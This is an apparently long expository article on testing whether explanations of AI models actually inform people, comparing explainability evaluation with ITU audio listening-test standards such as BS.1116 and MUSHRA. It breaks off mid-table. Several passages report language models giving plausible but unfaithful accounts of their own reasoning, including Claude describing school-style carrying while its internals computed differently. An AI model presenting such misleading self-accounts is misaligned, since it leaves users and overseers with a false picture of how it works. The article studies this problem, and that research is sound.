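# Testing Whether Explanations of AI Systems Inform People: Lessons from Audio Listening Tests

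## What does it mean for an explanation to inform someone?

A modern AI model follows rules that it learned from data, not rules that developers wrote, and these are stored in a very large set of numbers that nobody can read directly. A bank or a hospital can therefore see what a model decided without knowing why. Explainable AI, a research field also called interpretability, tries to explain why. It produces explanations in the broad sense of anything researchers show a person to convey why a model behaves as it does.

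Whether an explanation helps a person understand a model better is an empirical question, and researchers seldom test it properly. Audio engineers faced a comparable problem. The quality of compressed sound depends on what listeners perceive, and expectations easily sway their judgement, so the engineers wrote strict standards for listening tests. Researchers could use much of the same approach to test explanations. They would also have an advantage, because they can check what a person believes about a model against what the model does, whereas only listeners can report how good a recording sounds.

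### Kinds of explanation

A heatmap colours the parts of an input according to how much each contributed to the output. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that classifies the sentence "I like this movie" as positive. The heatmap shades each word by its importance to that classification, and "like" might be the darkest. The same technique works on the pixels of a photograph or the points of a graph.

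Other explanations concern the inside of the model. A neuron is one of the model's many small computing units. To picture what it responds to, researchers can start from random pixels and adjust them step by step until the neuron's response is as strong as they can make it. If the resulting image is full of dog snouts, a viewer will probably conclude that the neuron detects dogs.

Labels for internal features do a similar job in words. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can break down into features that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes features for Texas that became active when the company's model, Claude, answered a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced these with the features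 for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the label was right. A single model can have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a system in which other language models write the labels.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer method that turns an activation directly into a passage of text. One copy of the model writes the passage, and a second copy tries to rebuild the original activation from it. The passage counts as a good explanation if the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. Anthropic used these passages in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It also warns that they can be wrong. One mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text the model had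 read.

Finally, one can ask a language model to explain how it reached an answer. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had worked out that 36 + 59 is 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. The researchers' tools instead showed two parallel paths inside the model, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and understanding

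Claude's account of how it adds numbers would satisfy most readers, but it does not match how Claude adds them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. Some researchers call faithfulness "correctness".

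A thought experiment by Schuff and colleagues shows why a single score cannot capture both plausibility and faithfulness. They start with an explanation that is plausible and faithful for system A, then replace A with a system B that reaches its decisions differently, without changing the explanation. Readers find the explanation as plausible as before because nothing they can see has changed, but it is no longer faithful because it does not describe how B works.

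Understanding is a state of the person, and it concerns the model. It is the hardest of these terms to define. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose defining it by what a person can do, and they sort the relevant abilities into six clusters: recognizing, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. Which abilities matter depends on who is asking. In their example of a system that ranks job applicants, a rejected applicant wants to know the reason for one decision, the hiring manager needs to know how the system uses information about applicants in general, and a developer who wants to improve the system has to know how the code produces the ranking.

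A person's ability, which a researcher can test, may disagree with the feeling of understanding that the person reports. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, therefore separates objective understanding (how well people perform on a task such as predicting the model's output) from subjective understanding (how they rate themselves on a questionnaire).

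Each of the three properties can occur without the other two. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) give an example of plausibility alone in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. They asked the language model GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It said yes and explained that a BLT contains bacon and that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. The explanation is coherent and factually sound. Anyone who accepts it will expect GPT-4 to also say yes when asked whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but GPT-4 said no. Its answer did not follow the reason it had given, though that reason plainly covers the second question, so the explanation left the reader with a wrong idea of the model.

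An explanation can easily be faithful without informing anyone. A printout of all the numbers inside a model is perfectly faithful, as Chen and colleagues point out, but almost useless to a human reader. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less extreme case. People predicted how a simulated AI would classify wavy curves, with a heatmap meant to mark the stretch of curve that determined the class. One group of 51 saw heatmaps that marked the right stretch every time. They averaged 69% correct, where guessing would give 50%, and only 23 of them reached 80%. The heatmap showed where the deciding feature was, but participants still had to discover for themselves that a peak there meant one class and a valley the other, and many never did.

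In the remaining case, a person learns something from an explanation that is neither plausible nor faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg constructed an example in which a heatmap marks random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. The marks have nothing to do with how the model decides, and highlighted commas are not a convincing explanation. But a user who sees them learns that the model has made a mistake. If the question is yes/no and the user knows the correct answer, they can then predict the model's output exactly. This understanding is limited because the user still doesn't know why the model behaves as it does.

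These cases are partly contrived, but the available measurements suggest that in ordinary use, too, an explanation can have one of these properties without the others. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how plausible people judged an explanation to be and how well it let them infer the model's other answers. *ICE* (2026) compares faithfulness scores with the overlap between the words a heatmap method picked out and the words human annotators had marked as reasons. The absolute correlation was below 0.04 for every model, with about 400 examples each. A sample of that size could miss a true correlation weaker than about 0.14, and overlap with annotators is only an indirect measure of what convinces people. Still, neither result supports using plausibility as a substitute for faithfulness or understanding.

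### Simulation and uplift

If people show understanding through what they can do, an experimenter has to choose which ability to measure. Experimenters usually choose prediction, partly because prediction scores are harder to inflate than ratings. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs (*Evaluating Explainable AI*, 2020). The two standard tasks for testing this come from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017).

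In forward simulation, a participant sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. The correct prediction is the model's actual output, even if that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then reasons about a changed input. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally had the participant say what would have to change to get a particular output, but allowed for "related variants". Most later researchers instead change the input themselves and have the participant predict the new output. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model outputs "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" with the explanation that all birds can fly. A participant should then predict "yes" for "Can penguins fly?", and if the model outputs "no", the explanation has misled the participant.

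This works well for yes/no questions, but when a model writes free text, nobody can predict its exact words from an explanation. Limpijankit and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), therefore require readers to predict only some of the content. For example, a reader who learns that a model's news summaries include the key event can predict that a summary of a report on the 2024 Olympic opening ceremony will mention the ceremony.

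A high score on either task does not yet show that the explanation helped, because people can often guess what a model will do from the question alone. The quantity of interest is uplift, which is prediction accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) puts the comparison in symbols. Let x be the original input, y the model's output for it, x′ the changed input and e the explanation. A predictor P makes two predictions of the model's output for x′:

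- without the explanation: P(x, y, x′)
- with the explanation: P(x, y, e, x′)

Everything but e is the same, so a difference in accuracy between the two should be due to e.

Suppose people answer 100 yes/no questions about a model's outputs. They predict 60 correctly without the explanation and 68 with it, so the uplift is 68 − 60 = 8 percentage points. Random guessing would get about 50 right, and another 10 came from what people already knew or could work out from the questions, so the explanation accounts for a small part of the 68%. The uplift is also a net figure. An explanation that corrected 14 predictions and made 6 correct ones wrong would have the same uplift as one that corrected 8 and made none wrong. Uplift is negative if the explanation makes more predictions wrong than it corrects.

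To calculate the uplift from an explanation, we need to know how well people can infer a model's answers without it. Chen and colleagues report that people's inferences matched the models' answers about 80% of the time on yes/no questions, but they only collected inferences from people who could see the explanation. We therefore don't know how much the explanations contributed to the 80%.

Hong and Roth (2026) measured both accuracy and confidence in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Their 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with the model's explanation of its original answer. The explanations raised accuracy only slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4%, but raised average confidence considerably, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some participants switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive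 detail that was irrelevant to the follow-up question.

Uplift may not measure understanding, because a person can follow a procedure correctly without grasping what it does. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) notes that simulating a process does not necessarily imply understanding it. Baer and colleagues asked participants to describe the pattern the AI was using. Of the 23 people in the group with fully correct heatmaps who scored 80% or more, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some of the other 11 may have known more than they could put into words, since the shape of a curve is hard to describe. Even so, uplift is best read as evidence that information about the model's behaviour reached the person. It does not establish that the person could state the model's reasons or, as the comma heatmap shows, that the explanation was faithful. Uplift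 is still a minimum test. If people predict a model no better with an explanation than without it, on questions where there was room to improve, there is little support for the claim that the explanation informed them about the model's behaviour.

### Three levels of evaluation

Simulation is one of several ways to evaluate explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort these methods into three levels by whether people take part and how realistic their task is.

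| Level | Who takes part | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts or other real users | The real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the system's help |
| Human-grounded | Often lay people | A simplified task | Participants predict a model's output |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A computed score | A program counts how few input features a model uses |

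Application-grounded evaluation gives the most direct evidence because it tests the system's intended purpose, but it is slow and expensive, and experts are hard to recruit. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a demanding comparison with how much human-written explanations help other people do the same task. Human-grounded evaluation, which includes forward and counterfactual simulation, gives up some realism for more participants and tighter control. A listening test is similar because it reduces ordinary listening to short excerpts and a fixed set of judgements.

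Most published work uses functionally-grounded evaluation, which costs the least, and studies with people are comparatively rare. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider computed scores most appropriate once human experiments have validated the kind of model or explanation in question. A faithfulness score therefore needs support from studies with people before it can be taken as a sign that an explanation informs. The participants who stayed near chance with perfectly correct heatmaps show that a correct explanation can fail to inform.

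### Basic terms of experimental design

Calculating uplift requires a control condition, a version of the test that differs from the main one only in the thing under study. In the simplest case, participants answer the same questions with no explanation. Random assignment uses chance to decide who gets which condition, so that differences in skill or patience even out on average. Researchers can give each person one condition and compare groups (a between-participants design), or give each person all the conditions and compare each person's results across them (a within-participants design).

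Baer and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups, whose heatmaps differed in accuracy. Because every group saw heatmaps, the study can measure the effect of making heatmaps less accurate, but not how much a heatmap helps compared with no heatmap.

Hong and Roth used a within-participants design, which needs fewer people because each participant's own ability cancels out of the comparison. But their participants saw the explanation when they met the same question again, and people may do better or feel more confident on a second attempt simply because they have had longer to think. A control group that also answered twice, but without seeing an explanation, would show how much of the change came from answering a second time.

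## How are explanations usually judged today?

Researchers who propose a new way to explain models usually support it with a few examples, a table of computed scores, or both. Fewer ask people to rate the explanations. Even fewer give people a task that a good explanation should make easier, such as predicting the model's output.

### Hand-picked examples

The least formal evidence is a handful of explanations that the authors selected, with a description of what they see in them. Suppose a heatmap of a cat photograph is brightest over the ears. A reader would naturally conclude that the model recognises cats by their ears. If so, covering the ears should make the model much less confident in the label "cat", which is easy to check. Without such a check, the reader knows only that the heatmap looks sensible.

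Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field as a whole relied too heavily on intuition and too rarely stated hypotheses that a result could prove wrong. Judging pictures by eye made this worse, because researchers could pick the ones that suited them, deliberately or not, and because a vivid picture gives people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it reflects the model.

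Heatmaps were one of their two main cases. In a 2018 experiment that they cite, Adebayo and colleagues reset all of a trained model's parameters, which erases what it has learned. Many heatmap methods still produced nearly the same pictures. Some of these also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without using the model. Outlines catch people's attention anyway, so the heatmaps looked right for reasons unrelated to the model.

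Pictures of what a neuron responds to can mislead too. Leavitt and Morcos repeat Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to images of random static. A search for the neuron's ideal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static.

Some later work comes closer to what Leavitt and Morcos asked for. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), researchers who intervene on a model's internals more often state hypotheses that are at least weakly falsifiable. Anthropic's replacement of the Texas features with the California ones is a good example, since the model's answer could have stayed the same. The paper also lists what is often still missing: components with stable roles, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success. Experiments on a model's internals do not address Leavitt and Morcos's other complaint, that many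 researchers never ran controlled experiments with people.

*Listen to Interpret* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that explains a sound classifier's decision by playing back the parts of the recording that mattered most to it. In one example, the classifier had labelled a crying baby as a car horn, and the explanation sounded like car horns. A listener can guess from this what went wrong, but a single example doesn't show how often the method would be this helpful.

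### Computed scores

Most scores for heatmaps and similar explanations involve deleting or isolating the highlighted part of the input and running the model again. Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, report five scores of this kind for another method that explains sound classifiers with audio. They write the explanation as a mask M, which is 1 for the parts of the recording X that it highlights and 0 elsewhere. If f(X)_c is the classifier's output for class c, one of the scores is

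FF = f(X)_c − f(X ⊙ (1 − M))_c

where ⊙ means that the mask multiplies the recording point by point. If the output for "dog" is 0.9 on the full recording and 0.3 once the highlighted part is gone, FF is 0.6. Another score, input fidelity, is the share of recordings for which the classifier chooses the same class when it receives only the highlighted part.

Such scores are easy to compute and repeatable, but a useless explanation can do well on some of them. Paissan and colleagues tried a mask that highlights the entire recording, which explains nothing. On recordings mixed with white noise, it had an input fidelity of 100%, against 86% for their own method, and an FF of 0.34, against 0.33. They therefore also report how much of the recording each mask highlights, which was about 6% for their method. Some of their method's lead over others comes from the choice of scores, because they trained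 it to keep the classifier confident on the highlighted part and unconfident on the rest, which is close to what the scores measure.

Deleting part of a recording can also create artefacts that change the classifier's output unpredictably, as Parekh and colleagues warn.

### How many papers involve people?

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count the papers that test explanations on people. They spent three months working with a professional librarian to refine their searches of Scopus, a large database of academic papers and preprints. They searched titles and abstracts for "XAI", or words such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" near "AI" or "machine learning". They excluded reviews, workshop papers and papers not in English.

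A narrower search then found the papers whose title or abstract also had a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people scored each of these papers by hand.

| Stage | Papers | Share of all papers found |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability terms | 18,254 | 100% |
| Terms suggesting human evaluation | 253 | 1.39% |
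| On topic | 237 | 1.30% |
| Some form of study with people | 128 | 0.70% |

Even among the 237 papers whose wording suggested human evaluation, 109 had none. Some of these papers argued that a method explainable by design needed no test. Others compared explanations with labels that people had made earlier, without showing anyone the explanations.

The 0.7% figure is probably too low because the narrower search misses common ways of describing a study. The filter accepts abstracts that mention a "user evaluation" but rejects those that mention only a "user study" or "200 participants". It also misses papers that describe their study only in the main text, and nobody checked the roughly 18,000 papers it rejected. Rong and colleagues, who did search for "user study" and "participant", found 97 papers with user studies in nine conference series over five years, so it seems unlikely that all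 of Scopus held only 128 over a decade.

Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are imprecise, but point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share only from 0.7% to 7%. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one paper in five tested its method with users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. The share depends on which papers one counts, and 0.7% is best read as a lower limit, but on either count most papers do not test their explanations on people.

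The existing studies vary in quality. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many used students in place of the intended users, and some relied on two or three experts. Participants often had to do little more than say whether they thought something was explainable, or choose between the authors' explanation and an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors.

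### What user studies measure

The 97 papers in the survey by Rong and colleagues measure trust, understanding, usability, and how well a person and an AI system perform together. Thirty-one of them measure trust. Some researchers ask participants to rate a single statement, such as "I trust the system's recommendation". Others record how often participants accept the system's answer, although this also rises when an explanation persuades them to accept a wrong one. Usability covers whether people can spot a model's faults, as well as satisfaction, mental effort and perceived helpfulness, which researchers mostly measure with questionnaires.

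Only 25 of the 97 papers test objective understanding. Common tasks include forward simulation and saying which features a model uses or how its output would change if one feature increased. In 22 papers, participants rate their own understanding, and nine papers measure both. So about three quarters of the papers recruit people but do not test whether they understand the model better.

The studies also differ greatly in size. One had 1,250 participants across five conditions, while another had 12 school students per condition. Studies with specialists are smaller still, and one had five radiologists.

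Many of the studies compare explanation methods only with each other. One method can do best in such a comparison even if none of them helps people, so Rong and colleagues recommend adding a control condition without explanations.

### Two studies that used listening-test software

The user studies in both papers on sound classifiers used webMUSHRA, open-source software for online listening tests. It is named after MUSHRA, a test in which listeners rate several versions of a sound side by side, including a hidden reference and anchors. The software makes it easy to collect ratings, but the experimenter still has to decide which safeguards to use.

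| | Parekh and colleagues | Paissan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 | 15 |
| Recordings per participant | 10, drawn at random from 36 | 9, including 4 from the *Listen to Interpret* website |
| What participants rated from 0 to 100 | How well the explanation matched the part of the recording associated with the class | The same, while also paying attention to audio quality |
| Training | Instructions and a practice page | None reported |
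| Hidden reference | None reported | None reported |
| Anchors | None reported | None reported |
| Screening or exclusion of participants | None reported | None reported |

Without an anchor, the ratings are difficult to interpret. It is hard to tell whether the highest average reported in either study is good or bad if we don't know how listeners would have rated a random snippet of the same recording.

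The question participants were asked is a bigger problem than the missing safeguards. Parekh and colleagues told participants which class the classifier had predicted, and used only recordings in which that sound was present and audible. If the class was "dog", a participant could listen for barking in the explanation and rate how clearly it came through, without thinking about the classifier. An explanation that isolated the barking would score well even if the classifier had responded to traffic noise. The rating therefore measures plausibility. Parekh and colleagues note that an understandable explanation need not be faithful, and they measure faithfulness separately. Their choice of recordings also excluded mistakes like the baby and the car horn, where listeners might have learned the most from an explanation.

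Participants preferred the new method for music, dogs and alert signals, and an older method called SLIME for machinery impacts. They had no clear preference for the remaining classes. The evidence for these differences is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest, because the researchers tested each difference only in the direction the ratings already favoured. This halves the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance) compared with a test that allows for either direction.

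Paissan and colleagues added the instruction about audio quality, so their single rating combines how well an explanation matches the sound with how pleasant it is to hear. These can conflict. If a classifier relies on a burst of hiss, a faithful explanation should consist of hiss, which is unpleasant to hear.

Their results show signs of such a conflict. They tested a basic version of their method and two versions fine-tuned to sound more like the original recording. On five recordings that each mixed two sounds, listeners gave the basic version an average rating of 64.0, the better-liked fine-tuned version 67.2, and *Listen to Interpret* 50.8. But that fine-tuned version was less faithful than the basic one. In a separate computed test on mixed recordings, the classifier kept its original answer 74% of the time when it received only the fine-tuned version's explanation, compared with 81%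 for the basic version's. The ratings gap of about three points among 15 people could easily be chance, and the authors report no significance test for it. Even so, a researcher who had only the ratings would have picked the fine-tuned version.

### Preference ratings on a large scale

More ratings would show whether a result is due to chance, but not what the ratings measure. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) presents PASTA, which the paper describes as the largest dataset of its kind. It covers 20 methods for explaining image classifiers. Some methods produce heatmaps, and others list concepts that the model detected in the image. Five people rated each of about 21,100 explanations on six questions, which gives 633,000 ratings.

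Kazmierczak and colleagues took more care over their raters than the audio researchers did. A psychologist helped design the procedure, and the 24 raters received training in how the explanation methods work and attended weekly meetings to clear up confusion. All lived in India and were aged 19 to 37. However, the reported workload is inconsistent with the total number of ratings. To produce 633,000 ratings, each person would have had to judge about 4,400 explanations, but the reported number is 147.

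Four of the six questions ask whether the explanation matches how the rater would explain the class, whether it can be trusted, whether it is easy to understand, and whether people of other backgrounds could understand it. The other two ask how much the explanation changes when the image does. None requires the rater to work out what the model would do. A rater can therefore give top marks to a heatmap that covers the dog in a photograph of a dog, even if the model relied on other parts of the image.

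Raters generally preferred heatmaps to lists of concepts. They also rated explanations higher for being easy to understand (3.46 out of 5 on average) than for matching their own reasoning (2.83). Kazmierczak and colleagues then compared the ratings of heatmaps with four computed measures of faithfulness. For all six questions, the correlations were between -0.12 and 0.12. This may be partly because the computed measures are imperfect, but the result does not support the idea that people can recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it. The researchers agree that raters cannot judge faithfulness, since they cannot see how the model works inside.

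Kazmierczak and colleagues also used the ratings to train a program that predicts how people would rate a new explanation. They then used the program to adjust an existing heatmap method. When they optimised for the predicted rating alone, the heatmaps began to mark spurious regions and leave out other regions. For one image, the predicted rating rose from 4.13 to 4.32 while a faithfulness score fell from 0.098 to 0.033. For a second image, the rating also rose, but faithfulness hardly changed. Two images are too few to show how common the problem is, but the authors warn that optimising only for preference neglects the model's true behaviour.

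None of these three rating studies reports using a hidden reference, anchors and post-screening together. PASTA comes closest to post-screening, because it excluded some ratings as outliers when training the prediction program, but it does not state the rule for identifying them.

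## How does a standard listening test work?

The webMUSHRA software is named after MUSHRA, one of several listening tests that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has standardised. Engineers mostly use these tests to judge codecs, the programs that compress sound for storage or transmission and then reconstruct it. Many codecs save space by discarding detail that the ear is unlikely to notice. Instruments can measure how much the reconstructed signal differs from the original, but a large difference may be inaudible and a small one irritating, so the tests need human listeners. The ITU's rules are meant to make the results repeatable.

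Of the two main standards for listening tests, BS.1116 is for systems with flaws so slight that most people would miss them. The other, BS.1534, better known as MUSHRA, is for systems with flaws that are easy to hear.

### Small flaws: BS.1116

BS.1116 dates from 1994. Its current edition, ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), covers flaws too small to detect without tightly controlled experiments and suitable statistics.

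One listener at a time sits at a screen with three buttons. Button A always plays the original recording, the known reference. Of B and C, one plays the codec's version and the other plays the original again, as a hidden reference. Which is which changes at random from trial to trial. The listener can switch between the three at will and replay them as often as necessary, then grades B against A and C against A on this scale:

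| Grade | Difference from A |
|---|---|
| 5.0 | Imperceptible |
| 4.0 | Perceptible, but not annoying |
| 3.0 | Slightly annoying |
| 2.0 | Annoying |
| 1.0 | Very annoying |

Grades can have one decimal place. Because one of B and C is identical to A, the listener has to give exactly one 5.0 per trial. The ITU explains that some listeners seemed able to hear very faint flaws but cautiously gave both sounds 5.0. Under this rule, they have to make their best guess. A listener who thinks B sounds better than the original must still mark it below 5.0, because any audible change counts as an impairment, so a codec can't gain points by making the music more pleasant.

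The analysis uses the difference grade, which is the codec's grade minus the hidden reference's grade. If B was the codec's version, and the listener gave B 4.2 and C 5.0, the difference grade is 4.2 − 5.0 = −0.8. If the listener had mistaken the original for the codec's version and given the same two grades in reverse, the difference grade would be +0.8.

The codec's own grade can suggest a flaw that the listener did not hear. Suppose a listener hears no difference between the codec and the hidden reference. They must still give one of them 5.0, and suppose they always give the other 4.2. Over many trials, the codec will get each grade about half the time, for an average of 4.6. On its own, that looks like a faint but audible flaw. But the hidden reference also averages 4.6, so the average difference grade is 0, which is correct for a listener who heard no difference. The two grades in a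 trial also depend on each other, because the listener knows that one of the sounds is the original. ITU therefore allows average absolute grades as a first overview but rules out any statistical analysis of them.

Uplift works in a similar way, with accuracy without the explanation in the role of the hidden reference's grade.

Much of the remaining procedure exists because people can't remember the fine detail of a sound for long. Switching between sounds takes about 40 milliseconds, so listeners can compare two sounds while the first is still fresh in their memory. The switch must not make a click that could distract them, and they should be able to use it with their eyes closed. A session lasts 20 to 30 minutes, or about 10 to 15 trials, and then listeners take a break at least as long.

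### Larger flaws: MUSHRA

By 2001, when the first edition of MUSHRA appeared, broadcasters were also sending sound over the internet and other links with limited data rates, where some loss of quality was unavoidable. BS.1116 did not suit these systems well because, as ITU (2001) noted, it is poor at distinguishing small differences at the bottom of the scale. Suppose systems X and Y both sound clearly worse than the original. A listener who compares each with the original in a separate trial might grade both 2.0 ("annoying"), even though X might sound obviously better if the listener heard the two one after the other.

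The European Broadcasting Union had also tried the telephone industry's test methods on broadcast material. According to the ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), the current edition of MUSHRA, none of those methods combined an absolute scale, a comparison with a reference, and precise results from a reasonable number of listeners.

MUSHRA stands for "MUlti Stimulus test with Hidden Reference and Anchor". It puts all versions of an excerpt on the screen together, so that the listener can compare any of them directly. The standard gives an example with eight audio systems:

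- signals to grade: 8 systems + 1 hidden reference + 1 low anchor + 1 mid anchor = 11
- sounds available: 11 unlabelled signals + 1 open reference = 12

The open reference is the labelled original. The 11 signals form 55 pairs, and the listener can compare any pair by clicking between the two. For the same excerpt, BS.1116 would need eight separate trials, and the listener could not compare two systems directly in any of them.

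The anchors are copies of the original that have passed through a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies. The low anchor keeps frequencies up to 3.5 kHz and the mid anchor up to 7 kHz. Young adults can hear up to about 20 kHz, so both sound dull, and the low anchor sounds somewhat like an old telephone call. Broadcasters already used these bandwidths on their lines for coordinating staff (3.5 kHz) and for commentary (7 kHz). For the low anchor, the ITU specifies how sharply the filter must cut off, so that different laboratories can make the same one. It has also asked for more anchors, with flaws like those of current systems.

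The listener grades each signal with a slider from 0 to 100. The scale has five equal bands, labelled bad, poor, fair, good and excellent, and comes from tests of television pictures. At least one signal must get 100, because the original is among them, but nothing has to get a grade in the "bad" band. Only the slider for the sound currently playing can move. Otherwise, listeners who play two versions in succession and then grade the first could easily move the wrong slider, since there may be a dozen controls on the screen.

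According to ITU, listeners in a BS.1116 test first try to detect a flaw and then grade it. In a MUSHRA test, they form a rough impression of all the signals, sort them from best to worst, and then score them. Large flaws are easy to hear, so the hidden reference is no longer needed to test whether listeners can detect them. It is harder to decide whether, for example, a muffled voice is worse than a crackling one, which is partly a matter of taste.

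A MUSHRA grade therefore depends on the other signals in the trial as well as on the reference, so it is risky to compare a 60 from one test with a 60 from another. ITU says that additional anchors should not be used to rescale results between tests. It expects grades to fall mostly between 20 and 80. If the grades for most systems are above 80, the results may be invalid, probably because the listeners were inexperienced, the excerpts were too easy, or the systems were good enough to need a BS.1116 test.

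### Training, order and attention

MUSHRA requires listeners to train before the test. They hear the full range of flaws and all the signals in the test, and learn to use the software. Inexperienced listeners become more sensitive to flaws as they hear more of them, so without training they might grade the last excerpts more harshly than the first. Training also gives listeners time to decide what a grade of 60 means to them before their grades count.

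In the sample schedule for BS.1116, listeners train in small groups for up to three hours in the morning and grade in the afternoon. During training, they point out flaws to each other. The ITU says this can turn some people with little initial ability into experts for the purposes of the test. But listeners must not discuss how they would grade a flaw, presumably to keep their grades independent.

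Listeners can train on the same excerpts they will grade later, because a codec has no correct grade for them to memorise. But a test of explanations that asks participants to predict a model's outputs needs separate practice items, because participants who had already seen the outputs for the test questions could remember them.

Listeners hear the samples in random order because, during a test, they learn what to listen for and get tired. If everyone heard system X first and system Y last, nobody could tell whether a difference in grades came from the systems or from the order. *Subjective quality evaluation*, a textbook chapter from Aalto University, recommends a separate random order for each listener, which spreads the effects of learning and fatigue evenly over all the samples.

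Listeners judge only one attribute per trial. By default this is "basic audio quality", which covers every difference they can hear between a signal and the reference. Experimenters may add other attributes, such as where the instruments seem to be, but must ask about them in separate trials. The ITU warns that several questions about the same sound can overburden or confuse listeners and make all their answers unreliable. By this standard, the PASTA raters answered too many questions about each explanation, and Paissan and colleagues should have asked about audio quality separately.

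A trial should contain no more than 12 signals to grade, which leaves room for nine systems besides the hidden reference and the two anchors. The ITU does not explain how it arrived at this number, but it fits the general requirement that a test should not overload listeners so much that their judgement suffers. Experimenters with more systems may have to split them between trials and must report how they did so. Even 12 may be too many in practice. Aalto University recommends comparing two to five samples and notes that fatigue becomes a serious problem in tests longer than about half an hour.

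MUSHRA excerpts should last about 10 seconds and preferably no more than 12. Longer excerpts tire listeners, and their quality may vary too much for a single grade. A listener may then base the grade on the beginning, the end, or one passage played over and over. Longer excerpts are allowed in some cases, such as a test of a sound that moves slowly around the room, but the experimenter must justify them in the test report. Very short samples can reveal details that nobody would notice in normal listening, so MUSHRA requires any loop a listener plays to last at least half a second.

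### Choosing excerpts that expose differences

Both standards require "critical" material, meaning excerpts that put the systems under stress. Many recordings sound much the same through any decent codec, so if a test used only those, all the systems would get similar grades even if some failed badly on other material. No excerpt is critical for every codec, so experimenters have to search again for each test, using the actual systems. In MUSHRA, a small group of expert listeners chooses the excerpts from a larger set of candidates. The search must cover all the systems under test, and the experimenters must document it.

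The experts look for excerpts that make a codec fail, but each one must be something a station might broadcast, which excludes artificial signals designed to break a particular system. They should also consider how often each kind of material occurs in real broadcasts, and avoid excerpts so attractive or so tedious that they distract listeners from the flaws. The grades therefore measure how a system performs on difficult but realistic material, and its average performance may be better.

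The ITU suggests using 1.5 times as many excerpts as systems, with a minimum of five. Eight systems would need 12 excerpts, so each listener would complete 12 MUSHRA trials and give 132 grades in total. The same comparison under BS.1116 would take each listener 96 trials, or seven to ten sessions of 10 to 15 trials.

Critical material also affects what a negative result means. If listeners hear no difference between systems, there might be none, or the excerpts might have been too easy. Under both standards, experimenters must show that the test was sensitive enough before accepting a finding of no difference. In BS.1116, they may need to add trials with flaws that experts are known to hear. If the listeners miss those too, the result is weak evidence about the codecs.

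The same reasoning applies to explanations, where the critical items are those on which the model does something people would not expect. Parekh and colleagues did almost the reverse by choosing recordings that excluded mistakes like the baby and the car horn. Searching for difficult items is quite different from picking a few flattering examples, provided the search covers every method in the comparison and readers can see how it was done.

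### Mean opinion scores

The telephone industry uses a simpler test. A listener hears a sample of speech and rates it as excellent (5), good (4), fair (3), poor (2) or bad (1). The average over all listeners is the mean opinion score, or MOS. If 20 people rate a phone line and four give it a 5, eight a 4, six a 3 and two a 2, its MOS is 74 / 20 = 3.7.

The ITU calls this method absolute category rating. It is one of several in the ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), or P.800, and was already in the 1993 edition of P.80, the standard that P.800 replaced. In other P.800 methods, listeners compare pairs of samples, or hold a conversation over the line and then rate it.

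P.800 covers how a phone connection sounds to ordinary callers, who never hear the original voice for comparison. This explains most of its differences from the broadcasting standards. The table combines the ITU's rules with descriptions of usual practice from Aalto University and Psytechnics (2004), a company that presented an overview of test methods at a telecommunications workshop.

| | BS.1116 | MUSHRA | P.800, absolute category rating |
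|---|---|---|---|
| First edition | 1994 | 2001 | 1996, replacing P.80 |
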